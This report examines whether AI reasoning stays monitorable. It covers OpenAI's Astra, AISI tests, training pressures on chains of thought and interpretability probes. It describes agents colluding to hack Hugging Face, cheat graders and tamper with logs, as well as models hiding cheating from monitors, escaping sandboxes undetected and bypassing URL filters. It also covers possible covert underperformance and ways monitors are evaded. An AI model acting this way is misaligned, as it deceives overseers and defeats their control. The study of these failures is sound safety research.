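Astra is also harder to monitor when nobody asks it to hide anything. OpenAI ran the tests designed by Guan and colleagues on Astra and Sol, with Sol as the monitor. At most lengths, Astra's chains of thought were less informative than Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produces more chains of thought that are empty or nearly empty than Sol does.

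Shorter reasoning alone can lower the score. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of misconduct when the reasoning is long and 40 percent when it is short. If an older model writes short reasoning 20 percent of the time, the monitor catches 80 percent overall. If a newer model writes short reasoning 60 percent of the time, the monitor catches 60 percent, even though reasoning of the same length is equally informative in both models.

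OpenAI therefore compared chains of thought of similar length. With longer reasoning, the gap largely disappeared in three tests, including the impossible programming tasks. Operators who pay for longer reasoning can recover much of the lost monitorability, as Guan and colleagues had suggested for earlier models.

The gap remained even with longer reasoning in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions in which a patient's opinion may influence the answer. Changing the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A person could understand every word and still not learn why the answer changed, so this is a problem of faithfulness more than legibility.

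Wording did matter on the impossible programming tasks when the reasoning was short. Sol's reasoning tended to be explicit about bypassing a restriction, while Astra's often described the same trick as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI calls Astra's language mildly euphemistic and somewhat less legible, but says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. It attributes the remaining gap on these tasks mostly to the monitor's threshold for classing reasoning as suspicious.

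Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is real, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. A less reassuring reason is that, in one test, Astra was clumsier than Sol at hiding stolen figures. With the reasoning and the actions combined, Astra was still harder to monitor overall.

### What caused the change

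OpenAI was still investigating Astra's greater control over its reasoning when it released the model. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that architecture changes weren't responsible. Unlike in earlier models, control increased markedly during reinforcement learning, and it rose together with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

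In a November 2026 study of what drives these two abilities, OpenAI linked stronger unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the base model is about the next token. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Model-generated data and reinforcement learning could both increase control.

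This is consistent with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning left monitorability intact, because a model can become better at changing its reasoning on request without changing it when nobody asks. But that ability makes a good score in ordinary tests weaker evidence of how the model would write if it had something to hide.

In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at unwritten reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish both measurements. The correlation could partly arise because newer models are better at almost everything. If the link is causal, it will be very hard to avoid, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Even if a developer left the chain of thought alone throughout reinforcement learning, the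 resulting model could still need it less.

### AISI's results for several developers

AISI had warned of this kind of decline in May 2026. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations, and concluded that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. In December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported results from AISI's tests of models before their release. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

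According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. That is somewhat more than AISI's earlier estimate of 30.9 minutes. No earlier model in the comparison had exceeded about six minutes.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, when no one has asked them to.

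In a third experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made. The figure was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a newer one that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

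The Mythos figure comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest ones. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the results suggest that developers can't count on action monitoring to fully make up for what they lose when the reasoning becomes less informative.

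AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### How much of the decline is language drift?

None of these studies divides the decline into percentages, but they do indicate which causes matter most.

| Evidence | Language drift | Unwritten reasoning | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of Astra | Vaguer wording in a few tests | Shorter or empty chains of thought account for most of the gap | Much higher, but measured separately |
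| OpenAI's study of causes | Not one of its two measures | Increases with better pretraining and some architectures | Can increase with reinforcement learning and model-generated data |
| AISI's tests | Astra more compressed, with more unclear phrases | Problems of about 40 minutes, up from six | Recent models better at leaving content out |

Drift does appear to be the smallest part of the problem. The largest part in OpenAI's tests is missing text, where there are no words to misunderstand. The euphemisms OpenAI found are ordinary English, unlike o3's "marinade".

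The tests could still understate the effect of drift. Astra's compressed style makes its reasoning both shorter and harder to follow, so some of the effect OpenAI attributes to length may come from the change in language. Short reasoning is also only indirect evidence of unwritten reasoning, since a model may just tend to explain less. OpenAI thinks Astra now has both less need to write out its reasoning and less tendency to do so.

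OpenAI's use of Sol as the monitor could also hide some drift. Sol and Astra come from the same company and may have learned similar shorthand, so Sol might correctly interpret phrases that would confuse a person or another company's model. AISI checked the legibility of Astra's reasoning only in single exchanges, and has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in multi-step tasks. Agents do most of their work in such tasks, so this is the most important gap in the evidence on drift.

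### What the reasoning is worth in practice

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed why investigators want more than a record of actions. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and ended up hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

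The full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. In one excerpt, an agent reasons that another agent has probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and decides not to take part. In a log of actions alone, an agent that refuses to join a hack can look the same as one that never noticed it. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know which agents understood that the behaviour was wrong.

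OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and redacted parts of their report, though they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Some readers criticised the restrictive terms. The agents predated Astra's release, so the case shows how useful reasoning text was that summer and may overstate how much it would reveal about later models.

Astra's reasoning can still be revealing, however. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, AISI gave Astra a difficult task with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission before doing something questionable. In 27 percent of cases, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Some of its chains of thought showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Without the reasoning, AISI might have concluded that Astra had mistaken them for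 real approval.

The same reasoning also made the results harder to interpret, because Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only targets it recognizes as fake, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. AISI can investigate that possibility because these doubts appear in Astra's written reasoning.

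OpenAI also relies partly on monitoring to argue that Astra behaves better than Sol. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including the chains of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct and Sol received 73. But a model that reveals less would also receive fewer flags. The two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's misconduct but only about 42 percent of Astra's. Such a large gap in detection seems unlikely for offences such as taking a password without permission, which are visible in the model's actions.

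Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect from actions, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose. OpenAI says it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming. It also says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

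Outsiders normally see only summaries of the reasoning, and often see even less. In AISI's tests, up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

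## Can training keep reasoning readable, and what does it cost?

Developers can keep a model's reasoning readable with little loss of accuracy, at least in the models with published results. Keeping the reasoning honest is harder, because any training that grades it may teach the model to leave out whatever lowers its grade. A monitor is better served by a clumsy chain of thought that mentions a plan to cheat than by a fluent one that omits it.

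### Rewarding a single language

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward to stop the mixing of English and Chinese:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the rest of the reward. If one word in ten is foreign, the model loses 0.1 points, while a correct answer earns 1. The pressure can be much stronger than those figures suggest, because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all 16 attempts, with half of them entirely in English and the other half 98 percent in English. All 16 earn the same reward for correctness, so the language reward alone sets the advantages, which are +1 for the attempts entirely in English and −1 for the rest.

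R1's loss of accuracy from the language-consistency reward is less certain than summaries usually suggest, because *DeepSeek-R1* tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, not on R1 itself. The smaller model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. Its mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and its programming scores were slightly lower. The small model cited in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* lost no accuracy when the reward restored its language consistency from zero.

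A program can compute this reward by counting words, so there is no learned grader for the model to exploit. DeepSeek avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks because models tend to exploit them in long training runs. But a word count is crude. "Marinade" and "watchers" are English words, so o3's strangest passages would have scored almost perfectly. The reward therefore fixes the drift seen in R1-Zero but not the drift seen in o3.

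### Starting again from readable examples

Supervised fine-tuning can correct problems that a word count misses, because the model learns to imitate whole passages. After R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model answer many prompts several times each. DeepSeek kept only correct answers and threw out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples. It then fine-tuned the original base model, rather than the model that had produced them, on these and 200,000 examples of other kinds. The new model could learn the solutions that reinforcement learning had found without inheriting every other change to the weights.

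Creating the fine-tuning data for this reset took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together, or 3.4 percent.

Fine-tuning a model on readable examples may not keep its reasoning readable for long. The small Qwen model in DeepSeek's language test started from the same readable examples as R1, but it still began mixing languages once reinforcement learning resumed. A developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning between rounds of reinforcement learning or add a reward that keeps the language from drifting.

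Filtering of this kind is common. The forum post *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews the published recipes for several downloadable models and finds that nearly all begin with fine-tuning on selected chains of thought. Qwen3's developers removed examples that contained guesswork, incomprehensible text or reasoning that contradicted the final answer.

Legibility filters would probably miss subtle drift such as o3's "scoreboard", and they can also select for dishonesty. Suppose 100 of the training examples reach a passing answer by cheating, and 50 of those mention the cheat. A language model asked to pick out good reasoning might reject 45 of the examples that mention it and only five of those that don't. The next model would then learn from the 50 that remain, and 45 of those would be clear, pleasant prose that never mentions the cheat. The post raises this possibility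 but doesn't measure how often it happens.

### A stronger KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages any text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, so it doesn't require a definition of good English. At R1's penalty weight (β) of 0.001, always writing "marinade" where the reference model would write it once in a million times lowers the reward by only 0.014 points. With β at 0.02, it lowers the reward by 0.28 points, so the penalty for four such words would exceed the reward for a correct answer.

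The penalty is just as large for a useful idea that the reference model rarely produced, which is one reason some developers train without it.

The penalty can also make reasoning less honest. One group of researchers trained 32-billion-parameter models on programming problems that the models almost never solved. In the instructions, they described loopholes in the tests and asked the models not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway. In three pairs of runs on one model, the version trained with a penalty of 0.02 was consistently more likely to leave the cheating out of its reasoning than the version trained without one.

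This probably happened because the loopholes were too simple to need working out in writing. Describing them earned no extra reward, and the penalty favoured the innocent reasoning that the reference model would have written. Applying the penalty only to the finished code roughly halved the problem. The experiment used only three loopholes, all easy, so the results may not apply to cheating that takes planning. Even so, a developer can influence the honesty of the reasoning without grading it.

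### Penalising bad thoughts

The best-known warning against grading reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They trained agents to complete unfinished programs so that the code passed a set of tests. GPT-4o, which read the agents' reasoning, was very good at detecting attempts to subvert the tests, and much better than a monitor that saw only the agents' actions. The researchers then lowered the reward during training whenever GPT-4o flagged the reasoning.

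Under this scheme, an agent earned the full reward for an honest solution or for cheating without mentioning it, and was penalised only for cheating openly. An agent trained with this penalty cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without it. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating.

In one published sample, the agent trained without the penalty writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a function, and then adds the function. The penalised agent writes about why a counter in the program has the wrong value and discusses possible repairs, then replaces the test's check with a line that does nothing. Its text is unpolished and includes the phrase "Depurate differently", but a reader would probably take it for honest debugging. A monitor that saw the code might have caught the trick, but the researchers had hidden the agent's actions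 from the monitor to study pressure on the reasoning alone.

Other researchers have found that penalising particular content in the reasoning can also lead to hidden encoding.

OpenAI recommends against strong pressure on the chain of thought, even though the penalty improved performance a little. It suggests that companies wanting to show users presentable reasoning have a separate model summarise or clean up the original. A later OpenAI article, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, compares unpenalised reasoning to private thought, because training doesn't penalise the model for anything it writes in that reasoning.

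Taken literally, this advice would also rule out DeepSeek's language reward, since that grades the reasoning too. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two cases by asking whether a model can earn the reward for its reasoning while still describing the computation that earns the reward for its answer. An agent rewarded for writing in capital letters can do both, by writing "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS," but an agent that gains points for cheating and loses them for mentioning it can't earn both rewards while describing what it does.

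Researchers tested the idea by training models to insert hidden flaws in code and to track coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the two rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn, which may be why some earlier attempts to produce obfuscated reasoning failed.

By this test, a reward for writing in English is harmless, because English can express any reasoning, including a plan to cheat. A length penalty may be harmful, because in the coin-flip task it pushed the model into abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. A learned grader that scores reasoning for general quality is riskier still, because it may well mark down a sentence like "Let's hack". When the same grade rewards both fluency and apparent good behaviour, training for readable wording also discourages honest content.

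### Spillover and accidental grading

Training on a model's outputs can change its chain of thought even when no grader sees the reasoning, an effect called spillover. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning as well. Second, reinforcement learning gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if innocent reasoning tends to precede an answer that the grader scores highly, training makes both more likely.

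The paper offers a countermeasure for each route, and using both gave better combinations of monitorability and task performance than regular training. In principle, a developer could weaken the first route by having separate networks write the reasoning and the answer, and the second by not applying the output grader's reward to the reasoning tokens. Separate networks would make a model more expensive to train and run.

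Spillover may matter more than the accidents that have attracted attention. An error exposed 8 percent of chains of thought while Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research describes two earlier cases at the company. A separate error exposed less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training. The Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning.

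One of Redwood's researchers guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely due to Anthropic's training, mainly through spillover rather than the errors. Claude sometimes reasons in its answer, where graders are supposed to look, so it may not treat its reasoning and its answer very differently. His guess is informed, but no published experiment separates the effects of spillover from those of the errors.

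The larger error should have been easy to find. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will include at least one affected episode about 99.98 percent of the time. For an error affecting 0.01 percent, the chance is about 1 percent. Redwood suggests an automated check that would work better for rare errors. It would change only the reasoning and test whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Anthropic's safety case for the model didn't depend much on readable reasoning, which may be why nobody had built one.

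OpenAI has made the same mistake despite its policy against it. An automated search found that graders had received the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

If punishing bad thoughts teaches a model to hide them, a developer might instead reward reasoning that helps a monitor. Earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly brought small and inconsistent gains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that doesn't use a monitor. It measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output that follows, a quantity called mutual information.

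The model answers the same prompt several times. For each output, the method compares how probable that output is after its own chain of thought with how probable it is, on average, after all the chains of thought in the group:

reward = ln(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after each reasoning in the group) ÷ length of the output

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one ends in a one-token answer. That answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally probable after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help a reader predict which answer was coming.

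The method caps the reward for chains of thought that are already informative, so most of the training pressure falls on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for producing different outputs from a given chain of thought than a frozen copy of the starting model would. Without that penalty, the model could raise its score by inventing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. The first was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had been trained to shorten its reasoning. That earlier training had lowered its monitorability score on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. At one setting, the new training recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

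The second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The third, a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from made-up documents to conceal product defects, and then to conceal its reasons as well.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: attempts that pass honestly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
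| Programming: cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programming: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

When these rates are combined, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of programming attempts to 17 percent, and undetected denials fell from about 34 percent of replies to 2 percent. Both improvements are large but incomplete. The programming monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, and the support model disclosed defects 75 percent of the time, down from 99 percent before it was trained to conceal them.

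Longer reasoning doesn't explain most of this. When the researchers simply rewarded the programming model for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating. Copying the answer into the reasoning doesn't explain it either, since removing the copies hardly affected the results. On three sets of harmful requests, the training made it easier to predict from partial reasoning whether a model would respond safely, even though the reasoning got shorter.

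Much of the gain in programming came from the model changing its behaviour rather than confessing. It shifted towards reasoning that already led it to write correct code. That is welcome, but it means the method may work less well on a model that cannot find an honest solution.

### Does it escape the obfuscation problem?

It avoids the problem OpenAI found, because training doesn't involve a monitor that the model could learn to evade. But Anwar and colleagues say no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning, and they call for tests of whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

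A more basic limitation for language drift is that the reader in the formula is the model itself, so a chain of thought that only the model understands can score as well as one in plain English. The penalty on private codes discourages new meanings, but it would also tend to preserve any meaning that a word like "marinade" had already acquired during earlier reinforcement learning. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because a monitor may be unable to extract the information.

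The method is better suited to Astra's main problem, which is reasoning that leaves things out. But the published tests used much weaker models, mostly with faults that researchers had deliberately induced. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of attempts at each prompt. With 16 attempts, the method has to score 256 pairings of reasoning and output, and each pairing would take a lot of computation for agents that take many steps.

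### Who pays for readable reasoning

A company that trains and runs a model has to use extra tokens, run extra tests and perhaps give up a few points of accuracy to keep the model's reasoning readable, while much of the benefit goes to people who would suffer if the model misbehaved. Customers rarely see the raw reasoning, so they have little reason to pay more for a model that reasons clearly. A company that does this alone risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

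Developers of downloadable models have a motive to make their models' reasoning look good, because anyone can read it. MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a learned grader. The grader gave longer reasoning higher scores, so the model learned to write more, and the company had to keep recalibrating the grader.

OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought. It has also promised to publish monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, for as long as monitorability remains an important layer of its safety strategy. With Astra, it added a limit on further loss of monitorability but did not specify what the limit is, and outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it. Both commitments let the company decide when they stop applying.

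The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan, and that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer serve its current purpose. If so, the limit will soon be tested, and keeping to it could mean delaying a model.

Developers could share the burden of keeping reasoning readable by agreeing on a common limit. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue from the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 that AI must not become more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. Kaufmann and colleagues hope that their test for conflicting rewards can become the basis of an industry-wide approach. A more modest proposal, from the review of open-weight training, is for developers to disclose every pressure they put on the reasoning and to measure monitorability at several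 points in training. To be useful, the disclosure would have to include KL and length penalties, because a company could overlook them and honestly say that it doesn't grade the reasoning.

One objection is that a limit might hold back the most capable models. Sullivan and Koller's theorem supports this concern, but DeepSeek's loss in performance was slight. A stronger objection is that a required score becomes a target. Results depend on the monitor, the tasks and the length of the reasoning, so a company could choose conditions in which its model scores well, or train on similar tests until the score no longer predicts anything. Anwar and colleagues warn that good monitorability benchmark results could create false confidence.

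Outside review would help with this. Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report on accidental grading because OpenAI invited it to. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI revised the report to address the most important criticisms.

A ban on showing reasoning to graders would be easier to enforce than a minimum score, because an auditor could swap the reasoning in a sample of episodes and check whether the reward changed. But the ban would outlaw DeepSeek's fairly harmless language reward, and it would do nothing about spillover.

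## Can researchers read the reasoning from inside the network?

Researchers can read some of the reasoning inside a network. Interpretability tools, which examine the network's activations, can detect a concept such as grading even when the model has written nothing about it. Researchers can't yet use these tools to follow a long piece of unwritten reasoning step by step, and reinforcement learning may change the activations in ways that make the tools give wrong results.

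### How the tools work

A linear probe turns one layer's activations at a token, a list of thousands of numbers, into a single score. To build a probe for dishonesty, a researcher runs the model on statements labelled honest or dishonest and records the activations at a chosen layer. A fitting procedure then gives each number a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for dishonest statements and low for honest ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

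Researchers can also build a probe from a pair of prompts instead of labelled examples. Anthropic took the activations for "The Assistant is writing code:" and for a version that adds "in a training episode and will be graded on its correctness". Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction for being graded. With either method, a probe detects only what someone thought to look for, and it may respond to some other difference between the examples or prompts used to build it.

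A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labels. It must rebuild each activation by adding only a few of them together. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used a limit of 32 features per activation. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a name, such as "security bypass". The dictionary may have no feature for a concept that matters. The autoencoder in that study missed 52 percent of the variation in the activations even before reinforcement learning began.

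A newer method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt version is accurate:

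variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the method has its own version of the language drift problem. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it to imitate Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each token. A KL penalty later discourages it from straying too far from that starting point.

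*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, reports on NLAs trained from deliberately bad starting summaries, such as one that describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs. These NLAs rebuilt activations almost as well as normal ones, although 99.3 percent of their statements were implausible. In normal NLAs, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found instead that in three Claude models, descriptions became more informative during training. The post's results may not hold at the scale of those models, but they show that accurate reconstruction is not evidence that a description is true.

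The better evidence for NLAs comes from interventions. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

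NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the NLA descriptions well before the model wrote a word of it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

### Watching activations during training

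Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during post-training. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, then periodically sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 percent of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying ones.

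In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active as the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. Searching transcripts for features like this can reveal training problems, but it doesn't show how common they are.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. It sometimes fixed problems the probes revealed, but never used their scores as a reward. A probe's label was only a rough guide to what it would flag. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution from a project's version history.

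Anthropic also had a Claude-based investigator use an NLA to look for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations represented. Some of the findings add little to what the transcript already shows. In one case, the model split a web address into fragments to get past a filter, while writing only that it was checking whether the network was reachable. The NLA described a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter", but a monitor could have inferred this from the command.

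In another case, Mythos 5 was asked to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one search. The NLA's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, though the model had 2.43 million left and had written nothing about tokens. If the descriptions are accurate, they point to a mistaken reason for stopping that no reader could have found in the transcript, but they don't show on their own that it caused the model to stop.

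In September 2026, Anthropic described a finding about faithfulness in an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts, the model debated at length whether to take a harmful action, while the NLA readings suggested that it had already decided to. Anthropic had selected mostly transcripts that already looked concerning, so the finding doesn't show how often this happens.

### Unwritten awareness of being graded

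Anthropic first reported unwritten reasoning about graders in two training transcripts from Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA described the variable as a signal to "potential checkers". Anthropic didn't test whether the model's awareness of graders affected what it did.

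For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured how common such awareness was in coding tasks used for training. It picked 50 random tokens from the model's text in each episode, ran the NLA on them and checked the descriptions for mentions of grading. A Claude grader then used the context to decide whether the episode showed unwritten awareness. It also separated passive awareness that a grader exists from "exploitative" awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

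The system card gives the results only as a chart. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commercial blog post, puts the share at about 24 percent of episodes in environments where a model-based grader was easy to exploit, with about 6 percent exploitative. In lower-risk environments, the figures were about 3 and 0.5 percent. In Anthropic's own everyday use of the model, the total was about 3 percent.

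Sampling 50 tokens from an episode will usually miss brief thoughts. If awareness shows up in 10 percent of the tokens, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it shows up in only ten tokens out of 10,000, the chance is about 5 percent.

False alarms raise the estimate. An NLA that wrongly mentioned grading at one token in 200 would produce at least one false mention in 22 percent of episodes. The second check should remove some of these, and a constant error rate can't explain why the share was eight times as high in one group of environments as in the other. But the error rate might be higher on text that merely looks like an exam.

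Anthropic therefore compared the readings with grading directions taken from pairs of prompts. Activations lined up more closely with these directions in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, in episodes that the NLA had marked as aware of the grader. Anthropic couldn't find features for grader awareness in sparse autoencoders.

The most convincing check was to suppress the grading directions while the model worked. Mythos 5 then did less of three things that graders seemed to reward: presenting minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its good conduct, and declaring that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, while its solutions stayed broadly the same. This is good evidence that something related to grading influenced how the model presented its work, but it doesn't confirm the wording of any particular NLA description.

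Other factors also influenced these habits. When Anthropic rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, although measured awareness fell only modestly. Anthropic ran all these experiments on a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, and warns that the results could differ significantly in the released version.

In the high-risk environments, awareness rose over training, much as metagaming did in o3's written reasoning. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also detected an increase but flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

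A related measurement gives a reason for caution about the exact percentages. Anthropic used three methods to estimate how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was being tested: NLAs, probes, and asking the model afterwards. Each method could tell tests from real use, but their estimates correlated only weakly across the test transcripts. The methods may be picking up different kinds of awareness, or some may just be noisy.

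### When the concepts move

A probe relies on a concept staying in the same place in the network. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it could move the concept, an effect called representational drift. A probe fitted before that training might then give low scores to a model that is misbehaving, and the model's developer could mistake the low scores for improvement.

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. In a post introducing it, Taylor also calls on researchers to measure whether concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether any such change makes it harder to build working tools afterwards.

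*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives one such measurement, for the difference between reasoning and recalling facts. After GRPO, a new probe could still distinguish the two, but the cosine between the old direction and the new one was about 0.45 on average, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

To see what such a turn could do, suppose two groups of activations are four standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction. A probe aligned with the line between their centers classifies about 98 percent of them correctly. Along a direction 63 degrees away, the groups are only 1.8 standard deviations apart, and a probe classifies about 82 percent correctly, even with its threshold reset to the best value.

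Other reinforcement learning runs have barely changed models' internal representations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary check on public models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning alone, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the original direction, and the original probe worked as well as before. Models fine-tuned on another model's outputs had changed much more. This fits the pattern in *RL's Razor*, but *Linear Probes* rightly draws no general conclusion from models that had hardly changed.

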